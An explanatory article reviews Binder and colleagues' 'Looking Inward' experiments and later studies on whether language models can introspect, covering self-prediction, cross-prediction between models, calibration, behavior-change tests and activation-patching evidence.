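# Binder et al.'s "Looking Inward" Experiments on Whether Language Models Can Introspect

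## What the study asked and how it tested self-prediction

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text. They also produce self-reports, which are statements about themselves, such as that they are unsure of an answer, would refuse a certain request, or have no feelings. Self-reports are hard to interpret because a model trained on people's descriptions of their own minds, and on papers about AI consciousness, can produce a plausible one without drawing on anything about itself. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, gave the example of a model that outputs "I want a glass of water". People often write that sentence, so it is very little evidence that the model wants one.

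True self-reports and hedged ones can also come from training. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, simply because its developers trained it to. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, often answered questions about its experiences with statements like "I genuinely don't know what I am". Anthropic looked for the source of these answers using influence functions, which estimate which training examples most affected an output, and often found material about the model's character. *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes Anthropic's passage on this.

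In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort (2026) asked models how they would behave, for instance whether they would give in to pushback or misuse a tool, and compared their answers with what they did. The correlation was 0.04. Showing a model the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but the model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behavior just as well, at 0.28, so the self-descriptions mostly reflected general beliefs about AI assistants.

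To find a self-report that draws on the model itself, one needs a question that general theories and outside evidence can't settle. Such a report would be evidence of what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that outside observers with the same evidence lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, since you know whether you are hungry without watching your own behavior. The same paper describes a case that fails this standard. A model is asked to write a "crazy" or "factual" sentence and then estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. Whatever the real setting, it generally reports a high temperature for the "crazy" sentence and a low one for the "factual" sentence, which anyone could guess from reading the prompt.

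According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), privileged access usually means that self-knowledge is especially secure and that the subject gets it by a method nobody else can use. Only the method matters here, since the models below are wrong about themselves roughly half the time. The entry also reports Gilbert Ryle's deflationary view that people know themselves better than others know them mainly because they are always around to observe their own behavior. That view suggests an experiment that gives an outsider the same observations and tests whether the subject still has an advantage.

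### The definition and the two-part test

Felix Binder, James Chua, Owain Evans and six co-authors ran an experiment of this kind on language models. They released the paper in October 2024 and published a revised version in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Two of the nine, Ethan Perez and Robert Long, had sketched the approach in 2023. They proposed training models on many kinds of questions about themselves with checkable answers, hoping the skill would carry over to uncheckable ones, such as whether a model is conscious. Their list of possible training questions included "What would your response to question Q be?"

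Binder, Chua and colleagues changed their definition of introspection slightly between the 2024 and 2025 versions of *Looking Inward*. The 2024 version required introspective knowledge to come from internal states and to be absent from the training data. The 2025 version defines introspection as the ability to access facts about oneself that one cannot derive, logically or inductively, from one's training data alone. It does not specify where the knowledge must come from.

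To make this measurable, they use two models. A model M1 knows a fact F by introspection if:

1. M1 correctly reports F when asked, and
2. a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report F.

M2 has to be stronger so that its failure doesn't just reflect a lack of ability. Two facts that fail the test show how it works. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" is something M1 can report, but so can many other models, because the sum is easy. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is about the model itself and may well be true. It is still unlikely to count, because the information probably sits in the model's fine-tuning data or its prompt. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples.)

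Binder and colleagues acknowledge that M2's failure to report F is informative but does not prove that F could not be derived. A larger limitation is that M2 received examples of M1's behavior instead of M1's training data, which the researchers assume is roughly equivalent for the task. The substitution is understandable, since training one frontier model on all of another's training data is often infeasible. But if M1's original training data implied a fact about M1 that the behavior examples did not reveal, M1 could report the fact, M2 could miss it, and the result would look like introspection.

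### One question worked through

The facts in the study concern what a model would do if given a certain prompt. For example, one prompt asks for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and a model answers "Togo". That output is the model's object-level behavior. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the same model what the second character of its response would be if it received that prompt. The right answer is "o", because the model said "Togo".

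The list has no single correct continuation. All three names have four letters, so Togo fits, but so do Mali, Cuba and Chad, whose second letters are a, u and h. To predict the second letter, one has to know which country this particular model would name, not just geography.

The study asks models to predict a behavior property, meaning a feature of the output such as its second character, because a model asked for the output itself could ignore the hypothetical framing, answer the embedded prompt as usual and be right every time. To predict the property, the model has to arrive at an answer such as "Togo" and then work out its second character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might do this by self-simulation, internally computing the answer it would give and then reading off the property, but they did not set out to test that mechanism.

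In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that the extra step changes little, because fine-tuning may simply teach a model to read the question as "what is the second letter of the next country in this list?" That would be ordinary two-step reasoning, like naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". One of the researchers replied that the words "if you were asked" may indeed not matter, and that the difference lies in the intermediate fact. Two capable models can both work out who Clinton's mother was from what they have read, but nothing they have read tells them both that M1 would say "Togo". I think this reply is right, but it makes the argument depend entirely on whether another model can learn to predict M1.

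The two questions go into separate conversations because in a single conversation, the model could copy its prediction from an earlier answer or fit its answer to an earlier prediction. Psychologists can't fully separate the two questions when they study people. Binder and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Dries Bostyn and co-authors, who asked people how they would act in a moral dilemma and confronted them with a real-life version one or two weeks later. Those participants could remember their predictions, whereas a language model starts each conversation with no memory of the other. The researchers' prompts open with "Previously, you were asked the following question", although the conversation contains no such exchange.

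They also barred chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models can write out before answering. With it, a model predicting the second character of its response to "What's the next animal? Fish, Dog, Panda" could write "Lion" and then read the character off its own text. Without it, the model has to choose the animal and extract the letter in a single forward pass, one run of the network's internal computation. Perez and Long had recommended a restriction like this to keep models from learning about themselves by observing their own outputs.

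### Training and datasets

Training applied the steps in the Togo example to thousands of prompts. The researchers ran a model on each prompt at temperature 0, a setting that favors the most likely output, and extracted a property of the result. They then fine-tuned the same model on the hypothetical question paired with the correct property. They trained each model on about 30,000 such examples in a single pass, to limit memorization. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B ("Llama 70B" below).

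Six datasets supplied the training prompts, and six others served only for testing:

| Kind of prompt | Used in training | Held out for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a sentence | Wikipedia | Stories |
| Continue a sequence | Countries; colors | Animals; English words |
| Choose between two actions | Wealth-seeking; power-seeking | Short-term reward; survival instinct |
| Multiple-choice exam | ARC (science questions) | MMLU (many academic subjects) |

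The held-out prompts have new content but closely resemble the training prompts in form. Success on them shows that a model did more than memorize answers, but it gives little evidence about whether the skill would extend to unfamiliar kinds of questions.

The properties were the output's first, second or third character; its first, second or third word; whether it starts with a vowel; whether a number is even or odd; whether a choice matches a described stance, such as wealth-seeking; and whether a multiple-choice answer falls within a given pair of options. Exam questions are a weaker test of introspection than country lists because they have right answers, so a predictor that solves the problem will often match a capable model's choice.

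In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues had tried harder properties, such as the main character's name in a story the model would write and whether its film review would be positive. Most models could not beat a simple guessing rule on these, so the researchers left them out of the main evaluation, reasoning that a property no model can predict would not show which model predicts better. The reported averages therefore cover properties that models had some chance of predicting.

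The most-common-answer baseline always guesses the model's most frequent answer to a type of question, regardless of the prompt. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, guessing "even" every time scores 80%. The researchers computed the baseline separately for each model, task and property, and counted any score that did not beat it as a failure.

### What training changed

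Before training, the models did about as well as the baseline. Afterward, accuracy on the held-out datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 70B and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. The averages hide large differences between properties:

| Property | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% → 63.2% | 28.4% → 67.3% | 3.5% → 45.6% |
| Third word | 7.4% → 8.8% | 1.6% → 6.2% | 3.0% → 3.1% |
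| Second character | 19.0% → 49.8% | 19.1% → 47.6% | 16.0% → 32.3% |
| Even or odd | 40.4% → 60.7% | 57.7% → 63.2% | 60.4% → 45.9% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% → 74.4% | 51.2% → 64.0% | 42.0% → 73.9% |
| Matches a stance | 78.0% → 86.8% | 60.4% → 72.7% | 38.7% → 62.1% |
| Among given options | 77.5% → 92.3% | 84.6% → 89.3% | 71.1% → 86.6% |

Training barely helped models predict the third word of their output, and even GPT-4o failed to beat the baseline on this task. Binder and colleagues suspect that later parts of an output are harder to simulate in one forward pass. Training also made GPT-3.5 worse at predicting whether the number it would output was even or odd.

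Part of the improvement came from fine-tuned models answering as instructed, rather than from self-knowledge. Models without fine-tuning refused about half of the hypothetical questions. Some replied that a language model cannot predict what it would have said, and others broke the format, for instance by giving a whole word instead of one character. The researchers scored all of these as wrong predictions so that a model could not gain by choosing which questions to answer. Fine-tuned models almost always complied. Counting refusals as wrong probably explains why GPT-3.5 scored 38.7% on stance questions before fine-tuning, when random guessing would give about 50%.

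The averages alone don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer refusals and how much from better prediction. If fine-tuning had only ended the refusals and left accuracy on answered questions unchanged, initial refusal rates of roughly 34% for GPT-4o, 46% for Llama 70B and 56% for GPT-3.5 would account for the whole rise. Those rates are not far from the reported refusal rate of one half. But refusals varied by question. GPT-4o was right on 78% of stance questions before training, so it can have refused at most 22% of them.

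Even with refusals excluded, a gain would not be enough to show introspection as the paper defines it. Thirty thousand examples of a model's behavior contain a good deal of information about its habits, such as which words it likes to start with and which options it tends to pick. A model could learn those habits from the examples as an outsider would, without access to anything internal. Fine-tuning also changes the object-level behavior, and may make it more uniform and so easier to predict. To find out how much of GPT-4o's 49.4% came from the examples, the researchers had to give the same examples to a different model.

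## Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

Binder and colleagues call this experiment cross-prediction. M1 is a model, such as Llama 70B, that has been trained to predict its own behavior. M2 is a different model, such as GPT-4o, trained to answer the same kinds of questions about M1. Both models got the same number and mix of examples. The researchers then asked both what M1 would do with prompts from the held-out datasets. If M1 has nothing to draw on beyond the examples and its general knowledge, it should have no consistent advantage over M2.

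Fine-tuning changes a model's behavior, so the researchers took M2's examples from the fine-tuned version of Llama, the same version both models had to predict. This should have helped M2 a little.

They ran the comparison in both directions because a single result could have a dull explanation. If Llama predicts Llama better than GPT-4o does, Llama may simply be better at this kind of task, or the training settings may have suited it. In that case, Llama should also beat GPT-4o at predicting GPT-4o. It did not:

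| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | Another model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

For these three models, the advantage held across most datasets and properties. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points, and it disappeared on new prompts from the training datasets. Binder and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 struggled with several properties, such as the second character of a response, so a more capable model could make up for knowing less about GPT-3.5.

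### More data and clearer instructions

The researchers tested whether M2 would catch up with more examples by training GPT-4o on between 1,000 and 30,000 examples of Llama's behavior. Its accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.2% at 10,000 examples and then leveled off, ending at 35.1%. The main results give a lower figure, 31.8%, for GPT-4o predicting Llama, and the researchers do not explain the difference. Using the higher figure reduces Llama's advantage from about 17 points to about 13. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 leveled off in the same way, at 36.2%.

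The questions' wording could also have misled M2, since it referred to what "you" would answer when the right answer depended on a different model. The researchers replaced "you" with "another model" and retrained GPT-4o to predict GPT-4. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 35.7%, still far below the 48.6% GPT-4 achieved when predicting itself.

An appendix grid comparing the predictions of 17 model versions with every version's actual behavior suggests that M2 was partly predicting its own behavior instead of M1's. After training on Llama's behavior, GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 32% of the time and itself 42% of the time. After training on GPT-4o's behavior, Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 37% of the time and itself 45% of the time. Neither had seen any examples of its own behavior. This wasn't just because their own outputs were easier to predict. GPT-4o trained on its own behavior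 predicted the Llama-trained GPT-4o correctly only 34% of the time.

The likely explanation is that cross-prediction training taught M2 to work out its own answer and report a property of it. This is good evidence that the models use something about themselves when they answer, but it makes M2 a poor stand-in for a well-informed outsider. If M2 mostly reports on its own answer, its score depends on how often the two models would have said the same thing, and M1's lead partly measures how much their answers differ.

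### Calibration

Binder and colleagues also tested whether models can predict how likely their different answers are. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If the model were perfectly calibrated, it would say "a" 70% of the time when asked for the second character of its answer (for "cat" and "bat") and "e" 30% of the time (for "bear").

The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so they didn't tell either model that "bear" had a 30% chance. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 held-out prompts at temperature 1, where less likely answers also appear. They grouped the answers by how often they occurred and measured the average gap, in percentage points, between the real and predicted frequencies. Lower numbers are better:

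| Property | Model | Untrained | Cross-trained | Self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | GPT-4o | 20.6 | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| First word | Llama 70B | 23.4 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| Second character | GPT-4o | 18.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 |
| Second character | Llama 70B | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Matches a stance | GPT-4o | 45.6 | 42.4 | 6.9 |
| Matches a stance | Llama 70B | 24.8 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
| Among given options | GPT-4o | 26.4 | 18.0 | 11.9 |
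| Among given options | Llama 70B | 14.0 | 17.0 | 12.9 |

Models trained to predict themselves did best in seven of the eight rows. The exception is Llama's stance on questions such as whether to put short-term reward first. On those questions, GPT-4o predicted Llama's answer frequencies better than Llama did, and self-prediction training didn't help Llama at all.

Memorized habits explain these results less easily than they explain the accuracy scores. A list of a model's favorite animals doesn't give the odds of "cat" against "bear" for a particular prompt. But if M2 relies on its own tendencies to answer, it will get M1's odds wrong wherever the two models differ, so the comparison has the same weakness as before.

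### A model is the predictor most similar to itself

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) made this weakness their main objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Two models with similar training tend to give similar outputs, so each can predict the other fairly well by answering for itself. Since no other model is as similar to M1 as M1 itself, M1 would be the best predictor of its own outputs even if it had no special access.

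On this view, evidence of privileged access would have to be a same-model effect, an advantage in predicting oneself that similarity doesn't explain. The best test would compare the target with a nearly identical model. GPT-4o and Llama are much less alike than that, since they come from different companies and were trained differently. GPT-4 is closer to GPT-4o, and in Binder and colleagues' grid it predicted GPT-4o correctly 42% of the time, compared with 37% for Llama and 50% for GPT-4o itself. That ordering fits the objection, although GPT-4 may also just be a better predictor than Llama.

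Song and colleagues looked for a same-model effect in 21 open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so for a pair like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", one can compute which sentence it finds more likely, and by how much:

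ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Song and colleagues also ask the model which sentence is better English and measure how strongly it favors one answer over the other, which they call ΔMeta. If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its ΔMeta should correlate more strongly with its own ΔDirect than with another model's.

The researchers computed that match for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself, and controlled for how similar the two models were. The most useful comparisons were between versions of the same OLMo model (from the Allen Institute for AI) that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They began with 1,048 sentence pairs and kept the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because a sentence pair that every model gets right can't distinguish one model from another.

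A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, so the answers carried information. But they matched the model's own probabilities no better than those of very similar models. After the adjustment for similarity, they matched the model's own probabilities slightly less well than expected. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was also weak, never exceeding 0.25.

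In a second experiment, Song and colleagues asked models which of two words better continues a text. Half of the texts came from Wikipedia and news, and half were nonsense sentences or random words, which have no correct answer that could push all the models toward the same choice. They again found no same-model effect, even when they analyzed only the largest models.

Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so their result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, who also found little self-prediction in models without it. The tasks differ as well. Song and colleagues asked which sentence is better English, which a model can answer from what it has read about grammar without consulting its own probabilities, while Binder and colleagues asked about the model itself, such as what the second character of its response would be. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings, such as larger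 closed models, might give a positive result. But they show that a model without any privileged access can still predict itself better than dissimilar models can, and cross-prediction between GPT-4o and Llama can't rule out that explanation.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers a way to reconcile the two studies. It accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than other models are, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. It does not take the results as evidence that a model is aware of how it processes information. This reading seems reasonable on the evidence so far, but a nearly identical model would have learned almost the same abstractions, so a model's access would be privileged only relative to models fairly different from it.

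### A stricter standard

Binder and colleagues' test compares M1 with one outsider. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue for a broader comparison in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. By their definition, a model introspects if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They were responding to a looser proposal by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, under which an accurate self-report counts as introspection whenever the internal state helped to cause it. Song and colleagues object that, by that standard, someone who reads a thermometer and correctly reports a fever would be introspecting.

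Their test case was temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The "crazy" and "factual" sentences described earlier come from this paper. A further experiment tested whether models can at least guess their own temperature better than other models can. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote sentences at low or high temperature and judged which setting they had used. All four then judged sentences from each model, using only the prompt and the text. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

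Temperature may be unusually hard to introspect on. It changes how a program picks each word from the network's output, after the network has finished its computation for that word, so the network may contain no information about the setting. These models also were not fine-tuned for the task, and Song and colleagues say that Binder and colleagues found evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models.

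Even so, the stricter definition is hard for self-prediction to meet. An outsider who wants to know the second character of M1's response can give M1 the original prompt and read the character from its answer. For a one-word answer such as "Togo", this takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question, and it is almost always right, whereas M1's predictions are right about half the time. M1 could therefore predict itself better than M2 can and still fail Song and colleagues' test.

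*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports a similar problem in the introspection tests it examined. A linear probe, a very simple classifier, matched the models' performance using only a numerical representation of the input text. But the paper accepts that a model that internally works out its own response has a form of privileged access, because nobody can recover that response from the prompt alone.

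### Explanations by the model and by others

Some later studies compare explanations instead of predictions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned several models to describe what happens inside a target model, Llama 3.1 8B. In their main task, they gave the explainer a "feature", a pattern of activity inside the target, and asked what kind of text triggers it. A feature that responds to Tokyo, Paris and New York, for example, represents city names. They scored the explanations of unfamiliar features against existing labels, and measured how similar each explainer's internal activity was to the target's:

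| Explainer | Score out of 100 | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | — |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 0.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned version of a model explains that model better than other models do. Their table supports a weaker claim, because two other models explained the target's features just as well as the target did. One was Llama 3 8B, which has the same architecture and very similar training, and the other was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the target's chat version. The researchers also found that explainers generally do better the more similar they are to the target. When the target was Google's Gemma 2 9B, its chat version scored 57% at explaining it, while Gemma 2 9B itself scored 43%.

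These results fit the similarity objection well, and they come from fine-tuned models, which Song and colleagues did not test. They don't settle the question for Binder and colleagues' experiments, because describing a feature is a different task from predicting an output.

Another of Li and colleagues' tasks is closer to self-prediction. They gave a model a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B", and trained explainer models to predict how the answer would change without the hint. Qwen3 8B predicted its own behavior with 83.4% exact-match accuracy, compared with 58.1% when Llama 3.1 8B predicted it. Llama predicted its own behavior with 63.8% accuracy, compared with 56.7% when Qwen predicted it. Each model again predicted itself better than the other did, but the researchers tried only these two dissimilar models, and a model much more similar to the target might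 have done as well as the target here too.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations that models give without special training. In one example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

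gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The test for privileged access was to replace each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were more useful in all five model families, by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-5, 3.0 for Qwen 3, 2.7 for Gemini 3, 2.3 for Claude 4.5 and 1.7 for Gemma 3. Part of this advantage could come from models rereading their written reasoning before they explain. Gemma 3, which does not produce such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, but it was still statistically significant.

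Mayne and colleagues took every replacement explanation from a different model family, so they did not control for similarity. Unlike M2, the models that supplied these explanations were not trained on the target's behavior. Each had only explained its own answer, which happened to match the target's. If GPT-5.2 predicts that an employee will quit because she is new, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicts the same because her pay is low, GPT-5.2's explanation will naturally be a better guide to GPT-5.2's behavior. That helps in deciding whether to read a model's explanations, but it doesn't show that another model trained on the target's behavior couldn't have written an equally good one.

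Studies that gave the outside model better information have found less of an advantage for self-prediction. When Blandfort gave models a record of their own past behavior, their predictions of how they would act correlated with their actual behavior at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record, predicted their behavior with a correlation of 0.28. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), fine-tuned models had no consistent advantage at explaining their own behavior, and a model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether the behavior was its own.

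The designs line up as follows:

| Study and task | Fine-tuned for the task? | Most similar outsider | Did the model beat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, self-prediction | Yes | Another OpenAI model | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, effect of hints | Yes | Different family | Yes |
| Mayne and colleagues, explanations | No | Different family | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, features | Yes | Near-identical model | No |
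| Song and colleagues, grammar and word choice | No | Near-identical model | No |

Only the last two rows control for similarity, and neither shows a same-model effect. None of these studies fine-tuned a near-identical model to predict M1's outputs. Researchers could do this with an open model that has several training runs, such as OLMo. They would train one run to predict its own behavior, train a near-identical run on the same examples, and check whether the first run still predicts that behavior better.

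## Do self-predictions follow when a model's behavior changes?

Training M1 to predict its own behavior could teach it a fixed description of that behavior, and its predictions would then be out of date as soon as the behavior changed. If M1 instead computes what it would output each time it is asked, its predictions should change along with its behavior. Binder and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out which happens.

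Binder et al. fine-tuned M1 again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used another model's answers instead of random text so that the new behavior would still be sensible and about as complex as the old. The goal was to shift M1's behavior, not to make it copy Claude exactly. None of the 1,000 examples contained a hypothetical question, so the resulting model, MC, was never trained on a correct prediction of its new behavior.

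The researchers then took held-out prompts on which MC behaved differently from M1 and asked MC about its own response. Suppose M1 continues "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo", while MC continues it with "Chad". If MC predicts that its second character would be "h", it is right about its new behavior. If it predicts "o", it is describing M1. The table shows how often MC's predictions matched the new behavior and the old:

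| Property | GPT-4o (new / old) | GPT-4 (new / old) | Llama 70B (new / old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 43.6% / 22.5% | 47.2% / 7.2% | 47.7% / 12.6% |
| Second character | 33.8% / 23.7% | 45.5% / 19.6% | 21.4% / 17.8% |
| Third character | 24.9% / 18.3% | 30.9% / 15.6% | 13.7% / 16.8% |
| Matches a stance | 76.0% / 24.0% | 92.4% / 7.6% | 61.3% / 38.7% |
| Among given options | 66.4% / 33.6% | 78.0% / 22.0% | 30.4% / 69.6% |
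| Reported average | 35.4% / 21.7% | 33.6% / 12.2% | 30.4% / 19.5% |

The reported averages are lower than the five rows would give, presumably because they include other properties.

GPT-4o and GPT-4 predicted their new behavior better than their old behavior on every property shown. Llama's results were mixed. Questions about stances and given options have only two possible answers. On prompts where the right answer changed, every prediction therefore matches either the old behavior or the new, and random guessing would score 50%. On questions about given options, Llama's predictions matched its old behavior about 70% of the time.

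To check that GPT-4o hadn't just become more predictable, the researchers rebalanced its test prompts so that always guessing the most common answer would score the same on the old and new behavior. GPT-4o's self-predictions still matched its new behavior more often than its old behavior (36.3% versus 21.3%).

Memorized habits alone can't easily explain these results. Binder and colleagues add that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would probably not change in the same way on unseen prompts, so an outsider could not easily infer MC's new behavior from those answers. That is plausible, but they didn't test an outsider in this experiment, and they call the evidence indirect. The similarity objection still applies, since MC is more similar to itself than to M1.

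The models lost their ability to predict themselves when the researchers fine-tuned them on more than 1,000 of Claude's answers. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would help, but the researchers left such examples out to keep the experiment simple. Developers often fine-tune models on far more than 1,000 examples, so a model that learned to predict itself early on might lose the ability before release.

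### Training on out-of-date explanations

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, ran the closest follow-up, and they kept the self-explanation training going while the model's behavior changed. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, to explain how its response would change without a particular part of the prompt. They used three tasks:

- **Hints:** the model answers multiple-choice questions with a hint, as in Li and colleagues' study.
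- **Moral judgments:** the model reads a Reddit post and judges whether the writer behaved badly, with or without an added instruction that frames the story.
- **Refusals:** the model receives a request it might refuse, with or without a description of the user, such as "a certified sex-ed teacher".

The researchers wrote the training explanations from the original model's behavior and never updated them. Training minimized this quantity:

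explanation error + λ × behavioral drift

Behavioral drift is how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets how strongly training resists that movement. The main experiments used λ = 1, which reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it, so some of the training explanations became false. For example, the original model might answer A with a hint and B without it, so the training explanation is that removing the hint changes the answer to B. If the model now answers B either way, removing the hint no longer changes its answer.

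On new prompts where the original and current behavior called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fit its current behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. The coupling depended on keeping behavior close to the original. With λ = 0, behavior drifted much further, and the explanations fit the original model better than the current one.

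The researchers hypothesize that coupling develops when the training explanations stay mostly true of the model as it changes. To test this, they rewrote the explanations at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behavior. Coupling appeared when at least 70% matched and disappeared at 60% or below. This makes sense if a model can only learn to consult its own current answer when doing so usually produces the explanation that training rewards.

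Other results fit the hypothesis less well. Explanations written for Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time, yet training Qwen on them still produced coupling. A higher learning rate, which makes each training update larger, moved Qwen further from its original behavior and strengthened the coupling. Guo and colleagues say their account is incomplete.

They also compared the trained Qwen model's explanations of itself with those of a near-identical model, which the studies in the previous section did not do. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model both to behave like the first model and to explain that model's behavior. On the hint task, the copy's explanations of the first model were correct 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the first model's explanations of itself. This is stronger evidence of privileged access than a comparison between GPT-4o and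 Llama, because the two Qwen models started out identical. But the copy's explanations matched its own behavior better than they matched the first model's, so it seems to have been reporting partly on itself, as M2 did. The evidence is also limited to one comparison on one task.

Another of their experiments resembles Binder and colleagues' more closely. During the explanation training, they also taught the model to answer nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen". The training included no explanations of the model's behavior on these questions, but the model explained that behavior correctly 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time on nonsense questions that weren't in the training. A model without the nonsense training explained the new behavior only at chance level. Coupling also persisted after training on real chatbot conversations and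 on warm, empathetic replies, which tend to make models more sycophantic.

One of their findings may help explain Llama's mixed results. Some of their runs used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and coupling appeared only when that set was fairly large. Binder and colleagues also used LoRA for Llama. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes its models, so we can't tell whether LoRA explains the difference between Llama and the GPT models.

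### Do the answer and the explanation share a computation?

If a model explains itself by working out its answer again, changing the internal activity behind the answer should also change the explanation. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which copies a model's internal activity from one prompt into its processing of another. They chose pairs of prompts with the same hint, where the hint changed the model's answer in one prompt but not in the other. They then copied activity from a single layer and word position and measured the effect on the output:

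effect = (patched score − original score) / (source score − original score)

The scores show how strongly the model favors a given output. An effect of 0 means the copied activity changed nothing, and 1 means it fully reproduced the output of the prompt it came from. The researchers measured this effect on the model's answer and then on its explanation, using the same layers and positions for both.

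The two effects were closely correlated (r = 0.89). The correlation was lower in the model trained with λ = 0 (0.527) and in the original model (about 0.20). Training with the constraint on behavior therefore seems to have taught the model to use much of the same internal activity for both tasks.

These figures concern the answer the model gives with the hint present, but the explanation must also include what the model would answer without it. The researchers found a correlation for effects on that second answer only when they copied activity between the prompts in one direction, and they could not explain why. This test was also noisier. There is therefore weaker evidence that the model internally works out its answer to the prompt without the hint.

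### Self-simulation and the "same process" objection

Binder and colleagues illustrate self-simulation with the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". To predict the second character of its continuation, a model could compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers, as it would when finishing the sentence, then use later layers to extract "u" without having to output "Fuji".

Self-simulation would explain why predictions follow behavior. If fine-tuning changed the model's continuation to "Everest", the same two steps would give "v" without the model having to learn anything new about itself. Llama's outdated answers about given options suggest that it sometimes relied on something else, such as memorized habits. The patching results come closest to testing self-simulation directly, although they are from another model and another task.

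In the online discussion of the paper, another reader objected that these results don't require introspection, because a model's ordinary answer and its prediction will naturally agree if much the same process produces both. He compared this to splitting a dataset in half and fitting a linear and a logistic regression to each half. The two linear models might resemble each other more than either resembles a logistic one, but that wouldn't mean linear regression introspects.

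One of the paper's authors replied that the two answers may well arise from similar processes, such as self-simulation. He wrote that the paper claims only that models introspect by its own definition, and that this result wasn't inevitable, since before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 was worse at predicting itself than Llama was at predicting it. Another author added that people also learn about themselves by simulation. Someone who imagines choosing between letting a runaway trolley kill five people and diverting it to kill one may discover something about their own values.

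The reply largely agrees with the reader's account of the mechanism, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call it. The trolley comparison works better for questions such as whether a model would choose the wealth-seeking option, where a correct prediction reports something about its preferences, than for questions where the correct prediction is just "u", which reports very little.

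### Privileged access without self-representation

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel argue that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own internal states, such as "My answer was produced by guessing." They think self-simulation gives a model privileged access but lacks second-order computation, since extracting "u" from "Fuji" requires only a representation of the mountain's name, not of the model's own thinking.

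Singh and colleagues compare this to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. Every program uses values stored in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Language models likewise use their internal states for everything they do, including tasks that nobody calls introspection, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

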